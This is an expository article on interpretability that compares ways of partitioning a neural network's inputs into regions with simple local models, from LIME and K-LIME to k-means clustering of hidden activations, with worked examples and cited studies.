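# Finding local regions of a neural network's behaviour by clustering its hidden activations

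## What is a local region of a neural network's behaviour?

A neural network is a function that turns numbers into other numbers. For example, it might turn the pixels of a photograph into a score for each kind of animal, or the details of a house into a price. Training sets thousands or millions of internal weights so that the outputs fit known examples, but nobody can simply read the resulting rule off the weights. The rule may still be simple for some kinds of input. A network that prices houses might closely follow one formula for city flats and a different one for farms.

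A region here is a group of inputs for which one simple account describes the network. That account is usually a local model, a small model fitted only to the inputs in that region. Most local models multiply each input feature by a fixed weight, then add up the results and a constant. These models are called linear, though the strict term is "affine". *GRANITE* (2026) formally defines a partition as a set of non-overlapping regions that together cover the whole input space, each with its own explanation.

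In practice, such accounts are useful for checking why a network made a prediction. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example. Before trusting a prediction of "healthy", a user may want to verify that it is based on relevant clinical information and not on features that happen to correlate with health in one dataset.

### Layers, hidden activations and ReLU units

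A deep network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers, applies a linear transformation, and then applies the same nonlinear function to each resulting number. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers, and each number that a layer produces is the output of one unit, or neuron. For a single input, a hidden layer of 40 units produces a vector of 40 numbers, called the input's hidden activation at that layer. In a plain feedforward network, the later layers depend on the input only through this vector, so two inputs with the same hidden activation get the same output.

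The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a very common nonlinear function. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, which is written ρ(t) = max(0, t). A unit is "on" for an input if its value before the ReLU is applied is positive, and "off" otherwise. A network with two such units can compute the absolute value of a number, since |x| = ρ(x) + ρ(−x). In this network, the input 3 has the hidden activation (3, 0), and the input −2 has (0, 2).

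### Activation cells

The activation pattern of an input is the list of which ReLU units are on and which are off. For the input 3 above it is (1, 0), and for −2 it is (0, 1). All the inputs that share one activation pattern make up an activation cell. Inside a cell a ReLU network is exactly affine, and a network with one hidden layer is enough to show why. Its formula is

f(x) = W₂ ρ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

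where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights and b₁ and b₂ are vectors of constants. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Applying ReLU to a vector then gives the same result as multiplying the vector by D, so

f(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂) = Ax + d.

The matrix D changes only when some unit switches on or off, so D, A and d are constant within a cell. In the absolute-value network, A is 1 in the cell of positive numbers and −1 in the cell of negative numbers. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, derive the corresponding formula for any number of layers, with one matrix D per layer. In a classifier, the formula gives the scores, which a last step turns into probabilities.

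Within a cell, each on/off condition amounts to a linear inequality, so a cell is a convex shape with flat sides. The cells fill the input space without overlapping. Sudjianto and colleagues describe a toy network with two inputs, a first hidden layer of two units and a second of four. The two first-layer units switch on or off along the two diagonals of a square, which cut it into quarters. Where both are off, the second layer's input is constant, and so is the output. Where both are on, the four second-layer units cut the quarter into 11 cells. The whole square has 22 cells, although six units could in principle produce 64 patterns. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, note that a part of the input space on which the network is linear may contain more than one cell.

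### Between one account and thousands

Activation cells could serve as regions, since each has an exact local model, but there can be nearly as many occupied cells as training rows. Sudjianto and colleagues found 7,423 occupied cells on a credit dataset with roughly 7,900 training rows. Cheng, Na and Li (2026) object in *REALM* that explanations this localised are difficult to compare between inputs.

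A single linear model for all inputs has the opposite problem. For |x|, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best-fitting straight line is flat at a height of one half, which suggests that the output does not depend on the input. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, ran a similar test with a network trained to fit x·sin(x) plus a little noise, for x between −4 and 4. Eshbaugh scored the fits by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. The network reached 0.98 on the target, but the best linear imitation of the network scored about −0.01 against the network's own outputs.

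A single linear model often fits better on real data. One such model matched the outputs of a network that Eshbaugh trained to predict medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.92, so dividing that network's behaviour into regions would add little. For a network that predicts Californian house prices, the fit varied with income. The network was trained only on the middle 80% of the income range. A linear model of it scored about 0.65 in that range and about the same in the top tenth of incomes, but only 0.29 in the bottom tenth. The difference may come partly from testing the network on incomes outside its training range, but a single overall score would have hidden it whatever the cause.

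The usual alternative to a single linear model is to explain one input at a time, as LIME does by fitting a small linear model around each input. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) points out that this easily produces hundreds or thousands of explanations, more than a user can take in, and finds that most of them are redundant. From 500 local explanations, it selects a small subset by greedy search, then describes each input with a member of that subset. On the datasets shown, as few as five local models could match the original model's outputs about as well as all 500.

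That is good evidence that a modest number of simple explanations can be enough, but only four of their twelve test models were neural networks, and the search picked explanations directly, without using hidden activations. On Adult, a census dataset, a single linear model came within the error tolerance for only about 60% of the points, yet it had a lower average error on new data than the full set of local models. To be useful, a set of local models also needs a good rule for deciding which one applies to a new point. Seppäläinen and colleagues used the local model of the nearest training point, and they acknowledge that this has obvious limitations.

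### Accuracy and fidelity

A simple model that stands in for a network can be judged on both accuracy, which is how often its predictions match the true labels, and fidelity, which is how often they match the network's predictions. Suppose the true labels of four pictures are cat, cat, dog, dog, and the network outputs cat, dog, dog, dog.

- A simple model that outputs cat, dog, dog, dog has 100% fidelity and 75% accuracy.
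- A simple model that outputs cat, cat, dog, dog has 75% fidelity and 100% accuracy.

The second classifies more accurately, but it explains the network less well because it leaves out the network's mistake, which may be what an auditor is looking for.

For classifiers, *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) defines fidelity in this way, as the share of inputs on which the two predictions match. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, cites uses of this measure from 1995. When the outputs are quantities, researchers compare them by R² or average squared error. Some researchers, including Seppäläinen and colleagues, report fidelity as an error, so lower is better, but here higher fidelity always means closer agreement.

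A model can closely match a network's predictions and still be much less accurate than the network on the true outcomes. The linear model with an R² of 0.92 against Eshbaugh's insurance network scored only 0.67 against the true costs, while the network scored 0.87. An ordinary linear model fitted directly to the true costs scored 0.78, so the imitation had missed what made the network more accurate than a linear model.

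Accuracy sets a lower bound on fidelity. If a network and its stand-in are each right on 90% of inputs, they are both right, and so agree, on at least 80%. But they may disagree on the other 20%, where one of them is wrong. A study that reports only the accuracy of its local models therefore does not establish how well they describe the network.

### k-means

Forming regions takes a rule for deciding which inputs belong together. The most common tool is k-means, an algorithm that splits a set of points into k groups, or clusters. EPFL's *k-means*, a university course page, sets out the procedure:

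1. Choose k and place k centroids, for instance on k randomly chosen points.
2. Assign each point to the nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the mean of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The quantity that the algorithm tries to make small is the sum of squared distances from the points to their centroids,

W = Σⱼ Σᵢ∈Cⱼ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²,

where Cⱼ is the j-th cluster and μⱼ its mean. Each step lowers W or leaves it unchanged, so the procedure always settles. It need not settle on the best answer.

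Suppose we run k-means with k = 2 on the four corners of a rectangle four units wide and one unit high. The best split separates the left pair from the right pair. Each point is then half a unit from its centroid, so W = 4 × 0.5² = 1. But if the centroids start on the two left-hand corners, each right-hand corner joins the left-hand corner at the same height, and the clusters become the top pair and the bottom pair. The centroids move to the middle of the two long edges, no point changes cluster, and the algorithm stops. Each point is now two units from its centroid, so W = 4 × 2² = 16. Because k-means can stop at a poor split like this one, standard software runs it from several starting positions and keeps the result with the lowest W.

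The rectangle also shows the effect of scale. If the heights are multiplied by ten, as when converting them alone from centimetres to millimetres, the best split becomes bottom against top. Wongoutong (2024), in *The impact of neglecting feature scaling in k-means clustering*, measured the effect on 342 penguins of three species, described by three lengths in millimetres and a body mass in grams. Clusters found from the raw numbers, where mass dominates the distances, matched the species for 56% of the birds. After every measurement was rescaled to the same mean and spread, they matched for 96%. Hidden activations have no physical units, but their scales can still differ. If one hidden unit ranges up to 50 and another only up to 1, the first will dominate the distances. Whether to rescale the activations is therefore a choice that can change the regions.

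The choice of k isn't automatic either. W keeps falling as k grows, so k can't be chosen by minimizing W, and the other criteria commonly used to choose it often disagree. k-means also works best on round clusters of similar size, and it returns k clusters even when the data contain none.

### Which things go into the clusters

k-means needs only a list of points, and much depends on what the points are. EPFL ran it with k = 10 on the pixels of 10,000 handwritten digits, and one cluster gathered 621 sevens, 432 nines and 342 fours, which resemble one another as images. *Regional Explanations* (2026) instead clusters inputs by how much each feature matters to the prediction, and inputs that are close in that sense may be far apart as raw data.

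The hidden activations of a chosen layer can be arranged in a table with one row per input and one column per unit. The method clusters the rows, so each cluster is a group of whole inputs. An activation pattern records only which units are on, while a row also records how strongly each one is on. Cheng and colleagues observe that clustering these values can separate two inputs that share an activation pattern.

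Other interpretability work uses similar terms for different operations. *NeurFlow* (2025) groups neurons that capture similar visual features. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) cuts images into segments and clusters the segments with k-means to find recurring visual concepts. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) uses k-means to divide each image into areas with similar activations. None of these methods partitions the inputs, because NeurFlow's groups contain only neurons and the other two methods can put parts of one image in different clusters. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) does group whole inputs by their activations in a layer, using a different clustering algorithm, but the "activation pattern" in its title means such a group, not a list of on/off states.

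The rows of the table could also hold the raw inputs, in which case forming the regions requires no access to the inside of the network.

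## How are regions formed from the raw inputs, and where does that fail?

Several methods describe a model region by region using only its inputs and predictions. Some set the borders between regions without using the model, while others use its predictions to set them.

### LIME and the width of a neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016, and *Beyond Feature Importance* (2026) describes its steps. Given an input x, LIME generates artificial inputs around x, runs the model on each and gives more weight to those closer to x. It then fits a simple model, usually linear, to the weighted predictions and uses that model's coefficients as the explanation.

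The weight usually comes from a bell-shaped function of distance, for example

π(z) = exp(−‖z − x‖² / σ²),

where z is an artificial input and σ is the kernel width. An artificial input at distance 1 from x gets a weight of 0.02 if σ is 0.5, and 0.78 if σ is 2. The width therefore sets the size of the neighbourhood that the linear model describes. Take the absolute-value network, with artificial inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. A narrow kernel around x = 0.5 gives a slope close to 1, which is correct. A very wide kernel weights all the points nearly equally, and the slope falls to almost 0.

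A kernel can also be too narrow. *s-LIME* (2022) applied LIME to a wine classifier, and at a width of 0.1 every coefficient was zero. *Green LIME* (2025) points out that many of the artificial inputs lie so far from x that their weight is almost zero, so a narrow kernel leaves LIME with little to fit. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), a coefficient can change sign as the width changes, so that a feature seems to raise the prediction at one width and lower it at another.

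Researchers disagree about how large LIME's kernel width should be. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends large widths, while *Green LIME* argues that a highly nonlinear model needs a small one. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) notes that there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width on real data, where the true structure is unknown. The choice matters most near a decision boundary. In a synthetic example in *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022), LIME's explanations were stable deep inside a class, but near its edge they differed significantly between two widths.

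### K-LIME

K-LIME replaces LIME's moving neighbourhood with a fixed set of regions. The software company H2O.ai built it into Driverless AI, a platform that automates model building. Hall, Gill and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning Interpretability with H2O Driverless AI*, describe the procedure:

1. Run k-means on the input features of the training data.
2. In each cluster, fit a linear model to the complex model's predictions.
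3. Fit one more linear model to all the data, and use it for any cluster with fewer than 20 members.
4. Choose the number of clusters, K, for which the local models' predictions best match the complex model's by R².

This R² measures fidelity, not accuracy.

In one example, a complex model gave a 0.740 probability of default for a credit-card customer who did default, and the linear model for the customer's cluster gave 0.817. The second figure is the sum of a baseline of 0.418, another 0.251 because a payment was two months late, and smaller amounts for the other features.

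In this procedure, the complex model affects the number of clusters but not where k-means puts them. Suppose the inputs to the absolute-value network are spread evenly between −1 and 3. With K = 2, the best k-means split is at 1. The right-hand cluster gets an exact local model, but the left-hand one contains both slopes, so its best line is flat and has an R² of 0. The overall R² is still 0.95, which hides the failure. With K = 4, the borders fall at 0, 1 and 2 and every local model is exact, so a search over K would find four regions although two, divided at 0, would be enough.

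In *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2018) compared k-means with their own method for forming regions, LIME-SUP. They trained a boosted model, which adds up many small decision trees, on simulated data with six features, then used each method to divide the inputs into eight regions. LIME-SUP grows a single decision tree and places each split where separate linear models on the two sides best match the boosted model's predictions.

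On the simulated test data, the local models in the k-means clusters matched the boosted model with an R² of 0.68, compared with 0.83 for those in the tree's regions. On a loan dataset, the scores were 0.59 and 0.75. The k-means clusters still did far better than a single linear model, which scored 0.27 on the simulated data. The comparison was somewhat unfair to K-LIME, the k-means method, because Hu and colleagues set the number of clusters to match the tree instead of choosing it by R², and because the simulated inputs had no distinct clusters.

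### MASALA

Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *MASALA*, let the model's own trends determine the size of each neighbourhood. They had explained 20 predictions of an engine-lifetime model with CHILLI, a variant of LIME, and found that the best width differed from one prediction to the next. MASALA instead takes one feature at a time and looks for stretches of its range where the model's predictions roughly follow a straight line:

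1. For each training point, fit a line to the model's predictions for points with similar values of the feature, giving closer points more weight.
2. Calculate how dissimilar each pair of points is, using the formula below.
3. Cluster the points with k-medoids, a relative of k-means in which each cluster's centre is an actual data point. Fit one line per cluster, and keep changing the centres as long as this lowers the total error of the lines against the model's predictions.
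4. Separate clusters that overlap, and merge any that hold too few points or cover too little of the range. Repeat with the new number of clusters until that number stops changing.

The dissimilarity of points i and j is

Δ(i, j) = ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ + D(xᵢ, xⱼ) + | |N(xᵢ)| − |N(xⱼ)| |,

where wᵢ holds the coefficients of the line fitted around point i, D is the difference between the two feature values and |N(xᵢ)| is the number of points near i. Each term is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Two points are therefore similar if they have similar trends, lie close together and have equally dense surroundings. The first step still needs a distance threshold, but Anwar and colleagues argue that the explanations are much less sensitive to it than LIME's are to the kernel width.

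To explain an input, MASALA finds which stretch of each feature's range the input falls into. The neighbourhood is all the training points that share those stretches for every feature, and MASALA fits a linear model to the complex model's predictions for those points. In a house-price model, for example, a neighbourhood might contain every home of 40 to 90 square metres that is less than 20 years old. These neighbourhoods are boxes that partition the input space. Nine features with three stretches each would give 19,683 boxes, and some might contain very few points.

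Anwar and colleagues compared MASALA with LIME on a boosted model that predicts the remaining life of aircraft engines and on a recurrent neural network, a type of network for sequences, that predicts the air temperature at Heathrow Airport. The error in the table is the average absolute difference between the complex model's prediction and the local model's at 20 randomly chosen inputs, so lower error means higher fidelity. Consistency measures how similar ten repeated explanations of the same input are, and its maximum is 1.

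| Method (kernel width) | Engine error | Engine consistency | Temperature error | Temperature consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (0.1) | 70.84 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| LIME (0.25) | 70.84 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| LIME (0.5) | 70.84 | 0.63 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| LIME (1.0) | 66.95 | 0.73 | 4.66 | 0.94 |
| MASALA | 35.94 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

On the engine data, MASALA's error was about half of LIME's at every width. On the temperature data, LIME was almost exact at the two narrowest widths, but its explanations varied a lot from run to run. Almost any smooth model is nearly linear in a small enough neighbourhood, so a tiny error at the centre is weak evidence that an explanation is useful. MASALA's perfect consistency is also weak evidence, because the method has no random steps and would repeat a wrong explanation every time.

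Looking at one feature at a time can also hide a border. Suppose two features, x and s, are both spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the output is x when s is positive and −x otherwise. The outputs form a cross when plotted against x, and its arms average to zero, so the fitted lines are flat. When plotted against s, the outputs are spread evenly above and below zero everywhere, so neither trend reveals the border at s = 0.

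### Regions where explanations agree

*GRANITE* can find this kind of border. It starts from the fact that explanation methods often disagree about the same model. In the example above, one method might average the effect of x over all values of s and find no effect. Another might fix s at its value for one input and find a slope of 1 or −1. If we split the inputs at s = 0, the two methods agree on each side.

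GRANITE looks for a partition that minimizes the total disagreement,

Σₖ E[ Σᵢ ℓ(φ₁(i) − φ₂(i)) ],

where φ₁(i) and φ₂(i) are the two explanations of feature i, calculated within region k, and ℓ is a measure of size such as the square. The average E is over the inputs in the region. Checking every partition is impossible, so GRANITE grows a decision tree. It tries splits on each feature, keeps the one that most reduces the disagreement, and later removes splits that helped too little.

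In one test with a neural network that predicted hourly bicycle rentals, one level of splits left 26% of the original disagreement between averaged and individual effects. Two levels left 10%, and three levels, which give at most eight regions, left 3%. For a boosted model of the same data, GRANITE separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon.

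This kind of disagreement comes entirely from interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. In a region where the two explanations agree, the model is therefore close to a sum of separate curves, one per feature. These curves can be nonlinear, so a linear local model could still have low fidelity there. GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly, and may need many regions when they change smoothly.

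A rule such as "applicants in this region are refused" doesn't specify whether applicants elsewhere are refused too. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*. Their method learns a region A of inputs together with a region B of outputs. It scores the pair by multiplying the share of inputs inside A whose outputs fall in B by the share of inputs outside A whose outputs fall outside B. If those shares are 90% and 80%, the score is 0.72.

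### Clustering by feature importance

The points given to k-means need not be inputs or hidden activations. A third choice is the feature-importance vectors that *Regional Explanations* uses in a method called R-LOCO. The last four letters stand for "leave out covariates", and a covariate is an input feature. For each feature j, R-LOCO trains a second model, f₋ⱼ, without that feature and calculates how much worse it does on each input:

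Δⱼ = [(y − f₋ⱼ(x))² − (y − f(x))²] / σ²,

where f is the model trained with all the features and σ² is the variance of y. An input with p features gets a vector of p such numbers. R-LOCO clusters these vectors, and the average vector of a cluster serves as the explanation for all its members. If y is the true label, the result describes the data. To describe a network, y has to be the network's own output.

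*Regional Explanations* tested this on functions whose important features are known. In the simplest, the output is x₁ + x₂ when x₆ ≤ 0 and x₃ + x₄ otherwise. R-LOCO ranked the right features highest 97% of the time, compared with 89% when the same method clustered the inputs and 53% for LIME. A decision tree trained to reproduce the importance clusters split first on x₆, the feature that decides which rule applies, while a tree trained on the input clusters prioritized other features.

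The advantage nearly vanished on a harder function with interactions, where R-LOCO scored 67% and input clustering 65%. With k-means in place of its default clustering algorithm, R-LOCO scored between 57% and 64% on that function, slightly worse than input clustering. R-LOCO scored 94% when given the correct regions, so most of its errors came from finding the wrong ones.

Importance vectors can also lose the information that separates two regions. In the earlier example with x and s, both features have an importance proportional to x² on either side of s = 0, so the vectors can't distinguish the two sides. *Regional Explanations* proposes adding the signed differences between the predictions of f and f₋ⱼ to the vectors, but here both differences equal the output. The output is 0.5 both when x = 0.5 with s positive and when x = −0.5 with s negative, so these two inputs still have identical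 vectors even though different rules apply. R-LOCO also still depends partly on input distance, because it assigns new inputs to regions by their distance from the clusters' members in the original input space.

### The case for input regions, and their failures

An input region such as "working days" needs no further translation, whereas a cluster of hidden activations has to be described in terms of the inputs before a user can understand it. Boxes and tree branches are easier to read than k-means clusters, though, since a k-means border generally depends on many features at once. Methods that form regions from the inputs can also work when only a network's predictions are available, and they apply to many kinds of model. K-LIME is not tied to any model type, and *GRANITE* used the same procedure on a neural network, a boosted model and a random forest. K-LIME also takes less computation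 than LIME because it fits far fewer linear models, according to KNIME's *K-means LIME*, a page for another implementation.

The failures come mostly from assuming that inputs close to each other are treated similarly by the network. Ordinary distance counts every feature, including those that the network ignores, so irrelevant features can determine the clusters. KNIME tells users to remove irrelevant columns beforehand. K-LIME partly automates this. According to H2O's user guide, *Understanding the Model Interpretation Page*, when there are more than six features, K-LIME by default clusters only on those ranked most important by a random forest trained to imitate the complex model. This removes features that matter little overall, but it can keep a feature that matters a great deal without affecting which rule applies. Hall and colleagues also warn that very large numbers of features, or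 strong correlations between them, can make the clusters worse.

Pixel distance is an even worse guide. If the bright pixel in the row 0 1 0 0 0 0 moves one place to the right, the squared distance between the old and new rows is 2, while the squared distance from the original to an all-dark row is only 1. By this measure, a line in a picture is more like no line than like the same line moved by one pixel. This helps explain why k-means on raw pixels can put two pictures of the same object in different clusters.

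Finally, the distance between two inputs may not reflect how similarly the network behaves on them. The absolute-value network has opposite slopes at −0.01 and 0.01, which are close together, and the same slope at 0.1 and 2.9, which are far apart. Clustering the inputs with k-means will tend to group the first pair and separate the second.

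## How does k-means turn hidden activations into regions, and what does it gain?

We form regions from the inside of a network by running k-means on its hidden activations instead of its inputs. Researchers have clustered hidden activations since at least the 1980s, when Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg did so with NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. They found that its hidden units distinguished vowels from consonants. In 1990, Jeffrey Elman found clusters of nouns and verbs in the hidden activations of a network trained to predict the next word.

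### The procedure

1. Freeze the trained network, so that the same input always produces the same activations.
2. Choose a hidden layer.
3. Run a dataset through the network and record each input's hidden activation at that layer.
4. Rescale the activations or reduce them to fewer numbers, if necessary.
5. Run k-means on the resulting vectors.
6. To place a new input, run it through the network, repeat the transformation from step 4 and find the nearest centroid.
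7. Describe each region, for example by fitting a local model to the network's outputs for the inputs in it.

Steps 1 to 6 need neither the network's outputs nor the true labels.

Step 6 is the gate. If h is the hidden activation of a new input, the input goes to centroid μ₁ rather than μ₂ when ‖h − μ₁‖² < ‖h − μ₂‖². Expanding the squares gives

2(μ₁ − μ₂)·h > ‖μ₁‖² − ‖μ₂‖²,

which is a linear condition on h. In a ReLU network, h is an affine function of the input within each activation cell, so the border between two regions is flat inside a cell but can bend where it crosses into another. A k-means border between two clusters of inputs can't bend at all.

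### An example with eight inputs

Suppose a network has two input features, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, h₁ = ρ(x₁) and h₂ = ρ(−x₁). Its output is h₁ + h₂ = |x₁|, which does not depend on x₂. The data are the eight points with x₁ equal to −3, −1, 1 or 3 and x₂ equal to −10 or 10. We want k-means with k = 2 to separate positive from negative x₁, because the output is linear in x₁ on each side.

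The table compares two ways of splitting the points. W is the sum of squared distances that k-means is designed to minimize. The last column gives the mean squared error of the best local lines for the split with the lower W.

| Points given to k-means | W if split by x₂ | W if split by the sign of x₁ | Error of the local lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 40 | 808 | 1 |
| Standardised inputs | 8 | 9.6 | 1 |
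| Hidden activations | 24 | 8 | 0 |

When k-means clusters the inputs, it splits them by x₂, which the network ignores. Each cluster then contains the outputs 3, 1, 1 and 3, and the best line through them is flat at 2. A reader of these two local models would conclude that neither feature matters. Standardising the inputs, which gives both features the same spread, narrows the gap between the two splits but doesn't reverse it.

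The hidden activations don't depend on x₂, so the eight points become (3, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3), each occurring twice. K-means splits them by the sign of x₁, and the local models, x₁ and −x₁, are both exact. The centroids are (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the gate reduces to h₁ > h₂, which is equivalent to x₁ > 0. It therefore also assigns new inputs to the right region, even if x₂ is 500.

A user who knew that x₂ was irrelevant could have found the same regions by clustering x₁ alone, without the hidden layer. By clustering the hidden activations, the user can find them without knowing that x₂ is irrelevant.

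k-means can still go wrong in the hidden layer, even when it finds the split with the lowest W. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 3, as in the K-LIME example, that split is near x₁ = 1.2 and not at 0, because the long positive side accounts for most of W.

### Why hidden distances can be a better guide

The general argument for clustering hidden activations is that training shrinks the differences between inputs that don't matter for the task and enlarges those that do. If so, the distance between two inputs' hidden activations should be a better measure of how similarly the network treats them than the distance between the inputs themselves.

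Part of this argument holds however the network was trained, because two inputs with different outputs must have different hidden activations. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) apply this reasoning to subclasses, which are different kinds of input that share a label. If two subclasses had the same distribution of activations, the network would be equally accurate on both, so a large gap in accuracy means that the activations separate them at least partly.

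Whether irrelevant differences shrink does depend on training. In the first layer, before the ReLU, the squared distance between two inputs x and x′ is

‖W₁x − W₁x′‖² = (x − x′)ᵀ W₁ᵀW₁ (x − x′),

so the matrix W₁ᵀW₁ determines how much each direction in the input space counts. We can compare it with the average gradient outer product,

A = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

which measures how strongly the output f changes along each direction, averaged over N inputs. In the eight-point example, both matrices are zero except for the entry that belongs to x₁, so the first layer ignores exactly the direction that the output ignores.

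The neural feature ansatz is the conjecture that something similar happens in general, with W₁ᵀW₁ becoming proportional to some power of A after training. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) reports a correlation above 0.97 between the first-layer matrix and A on four tasks of classifying celebrity photographs.

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove the conjecture for L-layer networks with no nonlinear functions. They assume an idealised, continuous form of training and "balanced" starting weights, meaning that WₗWₗᵀ = Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ for each pair of neighbouring layers. Under these assumptions, W₁ᵀW₁ = A^(1/L). If the starting weights are unbalanced, the result still holds in the limit, provided training includes weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero.

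The balance condition also implies that the first l layers together weight the input directions by A^(l/L). Suppose L is 4 and A is 16 times as large along one direction as along another. Squared distances along the first direction then count twice as much as those along the second after one layer, 4 times as much after two, 8 times after three and 16 times after all four. In such a network, distances change gradually across the layers and reflect what matters to the output more closely in the later ones.

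The conjecture can fail with ReLU units. Tansley and colleagues give the example f(x) = ρ(x₁) + ρ(x₂), with inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants. The first layer gives every direction equal weight. But the average squared change in the output is three times as large when x₁ and x₂ rise together as when one rises and the other falls, so no power of A gives equal weights. Training therefore tends to shrink what the task doesn't need, but doesn't always do so.

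A is also an average over all inputs, so it can't show that a feature matters in one region and not in another. To study that case, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, generated data in groups, each with its own rule for the output. Some features identified the group, and the output depended on a different direction among the remaining features in each group. They then trained networks with one hidden layer on this data, without group labels.

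Many hidden units came to specialise in a single group, with weights that pointed almost entirely along that group's features. With 50 groups, 22% of the units that mattered in a ReLU network were specialised, compared with almost none when the weight directions were randomised. Of the specialised units, 99.5% had more than half of their total squared activation on inputs from their own group. In another experiment, with 25 groups, 16% of the units that mattered were specialised, and 66% of those met the same activation threshold. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the problem, every unit specialises early in training if the starting weights are small enough. When inputs that follow different rules activate different units, their hidden activations lie far apart, which helps k-means separate them.

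Training does not erase every difference that the labels leave out, however. Carbonnelle (2022), in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, found that networks that do well on new images distinguish subclasses such as orchids, roses and tulips even when all of them are labelled only "flower" in training. How clearly a network separates subclasses also depends on its type. Sohoni and colleagues trained two networks to tell digits below 5 from the rest. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, clearly separated the individual digits in its hidden activations, while a fully connected network separated them much less. A cluster of hidden activations may therefore contain one kind of input without corresponding to a separate rule.

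Seo, Lin and Li (2021) argue in *Mixture of Linear Models Co-supervised by Deep Neural Networks* that inputs belong together if the output depends on their features in the same way, however far apart the inputs are. A single input and its label aren't enough to estimate that dependence, and when there are many features, an input has too few close neighbours to help. The paper therefore uses a trained network to guide the grouping. Distance between hidden activations measures the dependence only indirectly, because it compares the activations and not the slopes of the network's output.

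### Which layer to use

Studies of image classifiers mostly find that clusters match the classes better in later layers. *HOLE* (2025) scored clusters of activations by homogeneity, which is 1 if every cluster contains only one class and 0 if the clusters carry no information about class. In the image network ViT-B/16, the first seven layers scored only about 0.05 to 0.07. *In Search of Meaning* (Bíla and Farkaš) clustered the activations in each hidden layer of a three-layer network for handwritten digits, then trained classifiers to predict an activation's cluster. These classifiers were more accurate in later layers, which suggests that the clusters there are easier to separate.

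The change can be sudden. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) tracked which images were nearest neighbours in each layer of a deep convolutional network. At layer 142, most of an image's neighbours still belonged to other classes, but shortly afterwards images of the same class came together almost all at once. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a thesis that describes the same result, reports that half of an image's neighbours were replaced over about 20 layers in one part of the network, about 30 in the next, and only one where the classes formed.

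These studies compare the clusters with class labels, so they don't show which layer gives the most faithful local models. A late layer can be a poor choice if its clusters only reproduce the predicted classes, because the regions then add no information beyond the network's output.

In the eight-point example, the extreme case is to cluster the outputs themselves, which puts the points with an output of 1 in one cluster and those with an output of 3 in the other. Both clusters have a W of zero, and a constant is a perfectly accurate local model for each. But both mix positive and negative x₁, and their local models only restate the outputs used to form the clusters. A new input with x₁ = 2.5 would get a prediction of 3. *AIA²* (2026), which looks for groups of inputs with high error rates, also objects that clustering by outputs alone puts unrelated inputs together.

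Clustering each class separately is one way to use a late layer without merely recovering the classes. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) do this with the last hidden layer to find tampered training images. Detection on handwritten digits improved when they left out the earlier layers. They suggest that early layers respond to low-level features, which may only add noise.

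Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, describe how their earlier tool HUDD chooses a layer automatically. For each layer, HUDD clusters maps of how relevant each unit was to the output, then keeps the layer whose clusters have the smallest average internal distance. But tight clusters aren't necessarily faithful, as the zero W of the output clusters shows. A more direct test would form regions at several layers and compare how closely their local models match the network. *Cluster Paths* (2025) avoids choosing a single layer by clustering several layers separately and recording the sequence of clusters for each input.

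### Recording and scaling the activations

A convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers for each of its filters. Chen and colleagues flatten these grids into one vector, which keeps the positions but can make the vector very large. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) instead averages each grid into a single number. A layer with 512 filters and 7-by-7 grids would then give 512 numbers per image instead of 25,088, but would lose where in the image each pattern occurred. The study then divides each vector by its norm, so that k-means compares the proportions between filters rather than the overall strength of the response.

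Scaling matters because the size of a ReLU unit's activation is partly arbitrary. The ReLU function ρ satisfies ρ(ct) = cρ(t) for any positive c, so we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the network's output.

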